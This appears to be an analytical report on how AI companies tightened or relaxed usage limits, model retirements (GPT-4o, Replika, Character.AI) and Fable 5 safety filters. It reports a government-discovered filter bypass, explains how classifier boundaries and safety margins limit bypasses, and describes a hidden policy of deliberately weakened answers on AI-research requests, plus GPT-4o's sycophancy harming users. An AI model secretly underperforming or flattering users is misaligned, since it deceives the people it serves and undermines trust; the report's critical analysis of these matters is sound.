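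On 29 August Anthropic announced that it would replace the bonus with a permanent increase of 25% from 14 September. Saini (2026) calculates in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* that if the old limit was 100, the summer limit was 150 and the new one 125, which is 25% more than in April but about 17% less than in August. Anthropic put the increase in its main announcement and the reduction in a reply below it. Users then attached a note to the announcement warning others about the reduction.

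If Anthropic had raised the limit by only 25% in May, it would have reached the same limit without having to announce a cut. Subscribers would have had less usage over the summer, but they probably would have complained less in September.

### Agent billing and reasoning limits

On 13 May, the day the bonus began, Anthropic also announced stricter terms for subscribers' use of its Agent SDK, a toolkit for writing programs that act through Claude. Subscribers could run agents built with the SDK on their plans. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, told its users that from 15 June Anthropic would count this use separately from use of Anthropic's own tools. According to *Anthropic Hits Pause on Claude Agent SDK Billing Change for Now*, subscribers would have had to pay the ordinary per-token rates for it.

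Anthropic called off the change on the day it was due to start. In *Anthropic Reverses Agent SDK Pay-As-You-Go Plan*, a personal news digest, ypyl (2026) describes the plan as cancelled and mentions that some analysts linked this to expected price cuts at OpenAI, though that is weak evidence of the motive. The suspension of Fable 5 three days earlier may also have made it a bad time to charge subscribers more.

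Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) describes the change as "paused" rather than cancelled. In an October update, Anthropic confirmed that agents still drew on subscription limits. It also gave Max, Ultra and Team subscribers monthly credits for agents run through per-token billing. Anthropic may hope to attract heavy users to per-token billing instead of forcing them into it.

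OpenAI gave way faster after it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints that the product now chose a model automatically, often a cheaper, weaker one. Within three days of the launch, chief executive Sam Altman had promised paying users 3,000 requests a week to the reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Many of the complaints were about GPT-4o, which he also promised to bring back, so it is unclear how much the limits themselves had mattered.

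OpenAI later had less trouble tightening a limit. It had temporarily removed the five-hour limit on its Codex and ChatGPT Work tools on 12 July 2026, just after releasing GPT-5.6. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users* reported that OpenAI gave one day's notice before restoring the limit. Subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan were exempt, according to Android Authority (2026). Anthropic announced its own reduction for Claude Code four days later, so unhappy customers of either company had less to gain by switching to the other.

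### Limits that survived complaints

Anthropic tightened usage with weekly limits that are still in force, although it has changed their size. The company announced them on 28 July 2025 and introduced them a month later, on top of an existing five-hour limit. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic estimated that they would apply to fewer than 5% of subscribers. Some people were running Claude Code day and night, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reported that many developers thought the company was punishing everyone for the actions of a few.

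Docker Hub, an online library of packaged software, is a useful comparison because Docker succeeded in tightening its limits once and failed the second time. In 2020 Docker found that 1% of its anonymous users accounted for roughly 30% of all downloads. In August it announced that, from November, anonymous users would be limited to 100 downloads every six hours and people with free accounts to 200. It expected the limits to affect about 40,000 internet addresses a day, or about 1.5% of those using the service.

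Docker limited the heaviest users first. It also enforced the limits on everyone for short periods before making them permanent, much as GitHub did with its planned outages. Developers told Docker that these periods helped them find programs they had not known relied on Docker Hub. Some of the heaviest use was accidental, such as a faulty process that downloaded something every three seconds.

Docker later planned stricter limits for 1 April 2025, as well as charges for downloads and storage. In February, Docker (2025) cancelled the download charges and postponed the storage charges indefinitely. On 1 April it left the old limits in place, saying it was still considering developers' feedback, and promised at least six months' notice of any future change. Its documentation still lists limits of 100 and 200.

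More people relied on Docker Hub in 2025 than in 2020, so this fits the idea that tightening gets harder as adoption grows. But the second plan was also broader, because it would have introduced new charges as well as limits, while the first only limited a small group of heavy users who paid nothing.

In 2023 Reddit, a discussion site, started charging outside developers for access to its programming interface. Several popular apps for reading the site closed because their developers could not afford the new prices. Volunteer moderators shut thousands of discussion boards in protest, but Reddit kept the charges, with exemptions for some accessibility apps. Users who wanted to leave could not take the communities or their archives with them, and many users had never used an outside app.

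### What the reversed changes had in common

| Change | Outcome | Rivals | Notice | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 leaving Claude plans, 2026 | Partly reversed | GPT-5.6 came out during the dispute | Two weeks, then one week after the suspension | Subscribers on most paid plans |
| End of Claude Code bonus, 2026 | Partly reversed, half of the increase kept | OpenAI tightened the same week | 16 days for the final terms | Claude Code users on most paid plans |
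| Claude agent billing, 2026 | Paused, not in force by October | OpenAI, possibly about to cut prices | About a month | Subscribers running agents outside Anthropic's own tools, share unknown |
| GPT-5 reasoning limits, 2025 | Reversed within days | Several AI companies | None | Paying users of the reasoning mode, share unknown |
| ChatGPT five-hour limit, 2026 | Went ahead | Anthropic announced a cut four days later | One day | Plus subscribers using Codex or Work, share unknown |
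| Claude weekly limits, 2025 | Held | Several AI companies | One month | Under 5% of subscribers |
| Docker Hub limits, 2020 | Held | Other libraries, less widely used | Over two months | About 1.5% of daily internet addresses |
| Docker Hub limits and charges, 2025 | Reversed | Other libraries, less widely used | At least five weeks | Free users and those facing new charges, share unknown |
| Reddit interface charges, 2023 | Held | None with the same communities | Too short, according to app makers | Users of outside apps, share unknown |

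The share of users affected seems to matter most. Both limits that the companies expected to affect at most 5% of users survived, even though heavy users are probably the most dependent and the most likely to complain. Their threats to leave may carry little weight, because a company saves money when it loses someone who pays $200 and costs thousands of dollars to serve.

Rivals also seem to affect whether tighter terms last. Anthropic made its largest concession just after a comparable model became available, and OpenAI restored its five-hour limit in the same week that Anthropic reduced its own. Longer notice gives customers time to organise as well as adapt, and it did not reliably keep companies from backing down. OpenAI's limit went ahead with one day's notice, while Docker abandoned plans it had announced weeks earlier.

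Like the older software withdrawals, these nine cases don't include changes that caused no dispute. The two small percentages are the companies' own forecasts.

### Whether companies would give way on safety too

Some of these companies backed down even though tightening would have saved or earned them money, so they might back down sooner on restrictions that mainly protect strangers. But a company that would have to pay for a disaster has a financial reason to keep those restrictions.

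Suppose, with invented numbers, that a usage limit saves a company $50 million but drives away customers worth $80 million. The company drops the limit. Now suppose that a safety filter also loses the company $80 million but removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $10 billion. The filter saves an expected $100 million, so the company keeps it.

The result changes if the company can avoid paying for most of the harm. If it would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, the same 1% chance has an expected cost of only $20 million, and the company makes more money by dropping the filter. Legal liability protects safety restrictions best when courts can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay. For the worst disasters, keeping the restrictions may depend on regulators or the company's conscience.

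Even under pressure from users, a company cannot serve more of them than its computers can handle, but it can loosen a safety filter without buying any chips. That makes safety restrictions easier to abandon than usage limits. However, new chips can remove the reason for a usage limit, as they did in May 2026, while they don't make a dangerous capability any safer. Some commercial limits disappeared because the company no longer needed them, so those cases provide little evidence about whether users can force a company to drop a restriction it still needs.

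Fable 5 went through both kinds of tightening within a few weeks. Anthropic moved the commercial deadline three times and then dropped it for some subscribers. The government's order took effect at once and lasted until the government lifted it. Anthropic then brought the model back with a stricter filter that blocked more harmless programming requests. This shows that a restriction can survive in a competitive market when the law requires it, but not that Anthropic would have kept the model offline voluntarily while subscribers complained and OpenAI prepared a rival.

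Many safety restrictions also affect few people. At launch, Anthropic's filters interrupted fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, so they look more like the weekly limits that stayed in place than the removal of a model from every subscription. A rule requiring every user to prove their identity would affect far more people, and a company would probably find it much harder to keep if no other company had one.

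## Removing GPT-4o and changing companion chatbots

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, in May 2024. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other in the study, which excluded the original model. Users therefore had well over a year to get used to GPT-4o before OpenAI first removed it.

| Date | Change to GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Outcome |
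|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | An update made it flatter users | OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaced it | OpenAI soon restored it for paying users |
| September 2025 | OpenAI began rerouting sensitive messages to other models | The rerouting continued despite complaints |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retired it | It did not return |

OpenAI gave no notice before removing GPT-4o in August. Willison (2025) reported that existing GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. Altman soon promised to bring the old model back for subscribers and watch how much they used it. By 12 August, every paying user could select it from the menu again. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported his pledge of "plenty of notice" before any future removal. When OpenAI later removed the model again, it gave users 15 days' notice.

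### Undoing an update and removing a model

OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering April update three days after it reached all users. Removing GPT-4o itself took two attempts, six months apart. This fits the idea that tightening gets harder as people get used to what they have, but time was not the only difference. Many users disliked the April update, and OpenAI replaced it with a version they already knew. In August, it replaced a model they liked with one they had never used. A popular update that a company withdrew after three days would be a fairer test of the effect of time.

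The April withdrawal was also less complete than it looked. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged at the time. OpenAI did not want to lose that version's improvements over its predecessor in mathematics, science and coding. After only a month, the company depended on a faulty version for reasons that had little to do with protest.

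Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe how the April update got through testing. In trials, users preferred a candidate version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it every day, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company has confirmed much of this, writing that some expert testers found the model slightly off and that it released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It did not say that daily return visits were the deciding factor, although it lists usage patterns among the things such trials measure.

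A short trial can measure whether people like a model, but it may miss harm that builds up over weeks of conversation. A company that relies on short trials to choose between versions could easily launch one that it later has to restrict and that users will be sorry to lose.

### OpenAI's reasons for retiring the model

In its 29 January notice, OpenAI (2026) gave only product reasons for retiring GPT-4o. It said that newer models had become warmer and easier to customise, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used.

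Officials inside the company also talked about safety. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, cites people briefed on the decision as saying that OpenAI had found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer models. The two sets of reasons are compatible. The previous October, Altman had publicly acknowledged that the model was harming some users, while promising that paying adults could keep it for the time being.

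The retirement is a poor test of whether people accept a restriction more readily when they know it is for safety, because OpenAI told users that it had built something better rather than citing safety. Many users disagreed that the replacement was better. A company facing lawsuits over a model may be reluctant to say that it is withdrawing the model because it is dangerous, but there is no direct evidence that this shaped the notice.

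Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% meant about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, while the Journal's reporters thought it could mean hundreds of thousands. The percentage also counts users who couldn't choose GPT-4o. Only subscribers could, and they had to select it in a submenu for each new chat. If, hypothetically, one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports a similar objection in a petition, that OpenAI had spent months switching people to GPT-5 automatically and then cited the low usage that resulted.

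That sequence may explain why the second removal lasted. In August OpenAI took away the model that most people were using. By February it had made GPT-5 the default, limited GPT-4o to subscribers and made newer models friendlier. Protest posts under #keep4o peaked around the February retirement, but OpenAI did not restore the model. The number of users affected seems to have mattered more than the volume of protest, as it did with usage limits. However, OpenAI also faced more lawsuits by February, which gave it another reason not to reverse the decision.

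OpenAI made some concessions on the models that replaced GPT-4o. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and some users found it cold. In October 2025, according to four employees with access to the company's internal messages, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that users would be able to choose friendlier personalities and that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. His stated reason was that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems. The timing suggests that competition contributed to these changes, but it does not show that Altman's explanation was false.

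### Rerouting sensitive conversations

Between the two removals, OpenAI tightened restrictions on GPT-4o explicitly for safety. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, users noticed that GPT-4o's answers had changed. Turley then confirmed, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, that the system was switching models for individual messages on emotional topics. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

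This restriction took away less than the August removal did. Subscribers kept GPT-4o for most messages, and OpenAI left the rerouting in place when they complained. But a person who valued GPT-4o for emotional support lost it in the conversations they cared about most, and might not have known at the time. A new petition demanded that OpenAI stop passing off another model's answers as GPT-4o's. A visible notice with each switch would have met part of that complaint without weakening the safeguard.

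### What the protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag on the social network X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model, and about 27% described attachment to it as a companion. About 6% described both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories. Of the 611 that fitted at least one, about two-thirds expressed attachment and under a third practical dependence.

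Lai also asked what turned private disappointment into demands about rights. A program searched each post for words about losing a choice and graded that wording by strength. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Grief was no more common in those 31 posts than in the others.

Reactance theory would predict this pattern, but 51.6% of 31 is only 16 posts, and a few prolific people could have written many of them. The two measures also overlap in meaning, because the rights category included language about choice and consent. People who complained bitterly about losing a choice were therefore likely to fall into that category, whatever had caused their anger. Lai treats the result as suggestive.

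Few of the posts discussed moving to a competitor. Many users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, and one wrote that without it "he's not Rui". A rival model that did the same tasks would still not be the same companion, so complaining was the only response that might bring the companion back.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages by 6,270 authors over a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each post could count towards two categories.

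| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights or unfair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal help with tasks, and shared history | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

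Among posts that made a demand, 46% included calls for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% included calls for access to the model. About 21% included objections to changes in the model's behaviour, such as rerouting, and only 1% included requests for compensation or similar redress. Better explanations might therefore have eased some of the anger even if OpenAI had still removed the model.

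An AI model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts. A human researcher rechecked the reasons given in a sample of 200 posts, and the researcher's labels showed moderate to good agreement with the majority vote of five AI models, depending on the category. The demands have not been checked in the same way. The percentages are best read as a rough ranking.

Neither study can show how many ChatGPT users minded losing GPT-4o, because people who were indifferent or relieved had little reason to use a hashtag that called for keeping it. The samples also favour losses that users can't fix themselves, such as the loss of a companion. A programmer whose prompts stopped working may fix them and say nothing. People in the larger study posted almost ten times each on average, so a small group could shape the totals. People may also exaggerate because they are writing for an audience. The posts don't show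 who cancelled a subscription or who felt better a month later.

Both studies describe people who had GPT-4o and lost it, but they also lack a similar group who started with its stricter successors. Comparing these groups matters most for judging the effect of late restrictions.

### Whether later models had lost their empathy

Many protesters complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this complaint with 14 scripted conversations on topics such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. Each script was run five times on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

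| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant, but those in the other two measures were. The most important result for safety came from a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini, the newer model, was not safer in every respect, because it was more willing to give advice that the judge thought should come from a professional.

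Keeman and Keeman's experiment does not establish their conclusion that users misdiagnosed what they had lost. It used GPT-5-mini, a small relative of the models that replaced GPT-4o for subscribers. The researchers accessed GPT-4o through the API, where OpenAI has never offered a permanent copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew, so they may have tested an older one. The scripted conversations lasted ten messages and could not reproduce months of shared history. No human clinicians checked the scores, and the first author's company sells the scoring tool.

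Users may also have meant something else by empathy, since a model can acknowledge a person's feelings correctly and score highly while sounding stiff to that person. OpenAI accepted that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The results are better evidence that GPT-4o missed some crises than that its users imagined the change. Most people who were fond of the model would never have talked to it during a crisis, so they could hardly have noticed those failures.

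### Replika's removal of erotic role play

Replika is an app in which people create a chatbot companion. It once ran on a model from OpenAI, and some OpenAI staff worried about users' emotional dependence on the app. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the two companies stopped working together, and that in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Replika continued without OpenAI, and its users kept having erotic conversations with their chatbots.

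In early 2023 Replika's owner, Luka, blocked its companion chatbots from erotic role play. Italy's data protection authority had just ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children. Users kept their companions, with the names and histories they had given them, but the chatbots now rejected advances they had previously accepted.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied the change to Replika as a natural experiment and ran further experiments. Users who felt their companion was no longer the same individual tended to mourn it and to value the new version less. According to Keeman and Keeman's summary, the Replika users in the study rated their relationship with the companion as more satisfying than most of their human relationships, behind only those with close family. About 37% called it a partner. Lai cites another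 study in which users described the change as equivalent to the companion's death.

A company can therefore make users feel bereaved by restricting a single behaviour, even without shutting the chatbot down. After the filter was added, some Replika users felt that their companion had become a stranger. These findings come from people who chose an app made for companionship, and they may not apply to someone who uses a chatbot to write reports.

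Within weeks Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before the change, but not for those who joined later. The company thus treated losing a permission as worse than never having had it, a comparison central to the case for launching strictly. This decision is some of the clearest evidence that existing users can force a reversal that newcomers do not get. It does not show how much more the existing users suffered, since Luka may have been protecting its income from people who already paid.

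Exempting existing users also weakens a restriction as a safety measure. If the restricted behaviour fosters dependence, the exemption covers the people who have had the longest time to become dependent. The reversal did not end Luka's troubles in Italy, where the data protection authority later fined the company, partly for failing to check users' ages.

### Character.AI's restrictions on minors

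Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, and teenagers were among its most enthusiastic users. Families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and severe distress. The company had already restricted romantic and mature conversations for minors, and in October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. It capped minors' daily chat time, lowered the cap over the following weeks, and closed the feature to them in late November. Minors could still use its other features, such as story and video tools.

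Unlike Luka, Character.AI kept its ban. The gradual reduction may have helped by giving teenagers time to say goodbye or find something else to do. The ban was also easier to keep because minors were, according to the company, a small share of its users, and because a company has more to fear from courts and politicians when the people at risk are children. Many adults who would defend their own right to an AI companion would also not defend a 14-year-old's. The company later agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits.

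The ban required Character.AI to work out who was under 18, which also burdened any adults the system mistook for children. Even if the company keeps the ban despite complaints, it may protect fewer people than the company hoped, because teenagers can lie about their age or move to a service with fewer safeguards. It is difficult to know how many did so and how many stopped talking to chatbots.

### The case for keeping GPT-4o and the case for removing it

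Some users had strong reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. One man told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and had since helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes users who called the model an accessibility aid for people with disabilities, chronic illness and neurodivergence. For them, a model that scores better on average may not replace one they have learned to work with. OpenAI may also be unable to build an equivalent. One of its developers said that chance affects a model's personality in every training run, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*.

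A California judge combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

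These cases do not show how much more dangerous GPT-4o was than other models. It was the default on the most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would account for most of the known cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. The accounts of people it helped are also limited as evidence, because nobody knows how those people would have fared with another model. The model's readiness to agree with people and mirror their feelings is the suspected cause of the harm, but it is also much of what admirers valued. This strengthens the case for removing the model, because OpenAI could not easily have changed that behavior without losing much of what they liked.

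Defenders of choice can reply that adults may take risks with their own minds, as they do with alcohol. That argument is weaker when the product affects the judgment a person needs to make the choice. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes one critic's view that the campaign to save the model was evidence of the danger, because GPT-4o had shaped its users to resist its retirement. This goes too far because it would treat any objection as a symptom, even one from someone who only wanted help with a novel. A follow-up of former GPT-4o users, including those who never joined the campaign, would be better evidence of whether the model harmed them or its removal did.

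People who accept the removal can still object to how OpenAI carried it out. After the August backlash, Platformer argued that users deserve at least several months to move to another model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. GPT-4o's risk was serious for some individuals but not catastrophic in that sense. OpenAI had also left the model available for six months after restoring it, so it is hard to argue that safety required a final notice of only 15 days. But more notice would have kept vulnerable people in contact with the model for longer.

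According to 量子位, the campaigners have since scaled back their demands, first asking OpenAI to restore the model, then to publish its weights, then at least not to delete them. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version, citing the company's rating of GPT-4o as a low risk for hacking, biological weapons and autonomous action. Those ratings do not cover the emotional harms at issue in the lawsuits, and nobody could recall the released copies if those harms proved serious. Keeping the weights in storage carries much less risk. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it has publicly released, and it kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it.

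OpenAI has also kept GPT-4o available to programmers for longer than to ChatGPT subscribers. It will shut down the last two general-purpose versions in its API on 14 January 2027, eleven months after removing the model from ChatGPT. It gave three months' notice, although its stated policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

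## Safety filters tightened and loosened after launch

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o entirely, but companies usually keep a model running and add or adjust a filter. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with strict filters on 9 June 2026, then both tightened and loosened them within two months. The makers of Grok, ChatGPT and Kimi started with more permissive releases and added restrictions later.

### What Fable 5 blocked at launch

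In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first model of this strength, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 was the first such model open to the public. Anthropic wrote at launch that it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the filters were too broad. It later explained that waiting for more accurate filters would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

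In earlier Claude models, the filter blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it extended the filter to most of biology and chemistry because it was worried about well-funded attackers and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, the models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained its models for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a filter cannot easily separate the two uses. For example, a scientist who makes a live vaccine has to grow the germ it protects against.

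Filters interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. A virologist might have been interrupted in every session and a novelist in none.

Biology questions blocked on Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable Claude model. A biologist who had been using Opus 4.8 could therefore still get the answers she was used to, but she missed an improvement that other users got. Security researchers who came from Opus 4.6 faced tighter restrictions, because Opus 4.6 had no classifier that blocked cybersecurity requests. This was true even though Fable 5 itself had not previously been more permissive.

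### How the classifier boundary works

Anthropic places requests on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, and the classifier blocks everything past a certain point. For Fable 5, it blocks clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests that could serve either research or an attack, and a safety margin of probably harmless requests. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter than in any earlier launch.

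Suppose a classifier scores each request's risk from 0 to 100. Most of the dangerous requests score above 60, but the classifier misjudges a few and scores them as low as 30. If the company blocks only requests that score above 60, those few get through. Lowering the threshold to include scores of 30 stops them, but it also blocks a patient's harmless blood test question, which scores 40.

The company can help this patient by raising the boundary to 45, but that also lets through some of the misjudged dangerous requests. It can instead leave the boundary at 30 and retrain the classifier so that questions about blood tests score 10. Retraining doesn't weaken protection as long as dangerous requests still score as high as before. Users see fewer blocks either way, so they can't tell which change the company made.

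A wide margin also limits the damage when somebody gets around the filter. Many bypasses unlock only a narrow set of requests, and if those lie within the margin, the answers are unlikely to help an attacker. The company then has time to repair the filter before anyone reaches something dangerous. The margin does not protect against a bypass that unlocks a whole category of harmful requests. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found such a bypass for Fable 5, though at launch it had acknowledged that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

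### The suspension and the stricter cybersecurity filter

Users began complaining about the filters immediately. Three days after launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that many users found them too broad. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

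At 5:21 that afternoon, the company had received the order that led it to suspend the model. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's filters.

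Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model it had released to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided they follow a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some from rivals, and found that they could produce the same results without any bypass. If so, the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the order contained no evidence that outsiders could use to check it.

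There was also no agreed scale for such disputes. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and find. A bypass that only unlocked what weaker models could already do would score low on the first criterion. With such a scale, the government might have asked for a repaired filter while the model stayed online, although it might also have scored the bypass differently.

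Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic had trained in close consultation with the government. The company reported that the classifier blocked the behaviour in question more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the classifier inconvenienced these programmers for a very small gain in safety.

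Alberto's newsletter post *Fable is Back* called the stricter filter "the one clearly backward move" in the relaunch, since coding is the main use of such models. It predicted that Anthropic would side with the government in future disputes, because annoyed users provide revenue but the government can shut the company down. The post also quoted a letter in which the Commerce Secretary reserved the right to bring the controls back. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to keep the stricter filter even if it lost customers.

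The restriction seems to have lasted. In guidance updated in the autumn, Anthropic still warned users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity work, though it said Fable 5 could help with routine tasks. Its billing rules also suggest that the restriction remained. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any answer appears if they concern biology, distillation or AI development, where it says false positives were lowest as of September. It does not charge for cybersecurity blocks, presumably because that filter still stops harmless requests more often.

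Fable 5's return with extra coding blocks is only a weak test of how users react to a late restriction, because they had used the model for three days and then gone without it for almost three weeks. A programmer on 1 July may have compared the stricter Fable 5 with having no Fable 5, and seen it as a gain. For example, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) focused on the return and did not mention the extra coding blocks.

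### Loosening the biology filter

In early August Anthropic updated the biology filter, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. The change mainly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and doctors and nurses who wanted help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and pointed researchers to trusted access.

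Anthropic appears to have both retrained the classifier and moved the boundary. It says the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and its diagram shows the boundary further towards the harmful end. It checked that the new version would "generally" still block harmful and dual-use research. But it did not publish how many dangerous requests each version missed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the update weakened protection.

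If Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with no biology filter and added the August version two months later, patients and students would have had the same access from August onwards as they do now. But virologists would have lost answers they had relied on all summer, and anyone planning an attack could have saved what the model told them. Because Anthropic started with a strict filter, virologists had no such answers to lose, and patients noticed an improvement.

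But because the filters started out strict, for two months a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered questions from patients and students that Anthropic later decided were safe enough for Fable 5. It is unknown how much worse those answers were. Opus 4.8 was still a strong model, and the difference may have been slight for a question about a routine blood test.

Users have also become used to the August boundary. If Anthropic finds it too permissive, the company will have to take away answers that people have been getting for months. Starting with strict filters makes the first change easier, but each loosening may be hard to reverse.

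### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden restriction. When it detected a request about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them, it would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's system card, a 319-page document about safety testing. The company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

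Critics protested within hours. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher working on open models, as calling it "appalling" to lose access for his work in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy lent support to people who think AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Some AI safety experts who usually agree with the company also objected.

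By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible filter to learn what it blocks, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could release a hidden filter sooner and make it narrower, with very few false positives.

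The reversal was arguably a retreat from safety. Anthropic had a security reason for hiding the limits, but it made them visible within about a day, without learning anything new about the danger. This helped anyone trying to find out exactly where the limits applied. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

But Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Flagged requests now went openly to Opus 4.8, so users knew when Fable 5 had declined to answer, but they still didn't get its answer. In the autumn, the company still listed AI development among Fable 5's blocked subjects. Willison had wanted Anthropic to go further and drop this category of refusals altogether.

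Hiding the limits could also have done harm. A researcher who gets a weak answer may give up a good idea or build on a bad one, and some of these researchers are trying to make AI safer. Because nobody could have told a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, three affected requests in 10,000 would have been enough to make people wonder whether other answers had been weakened too.

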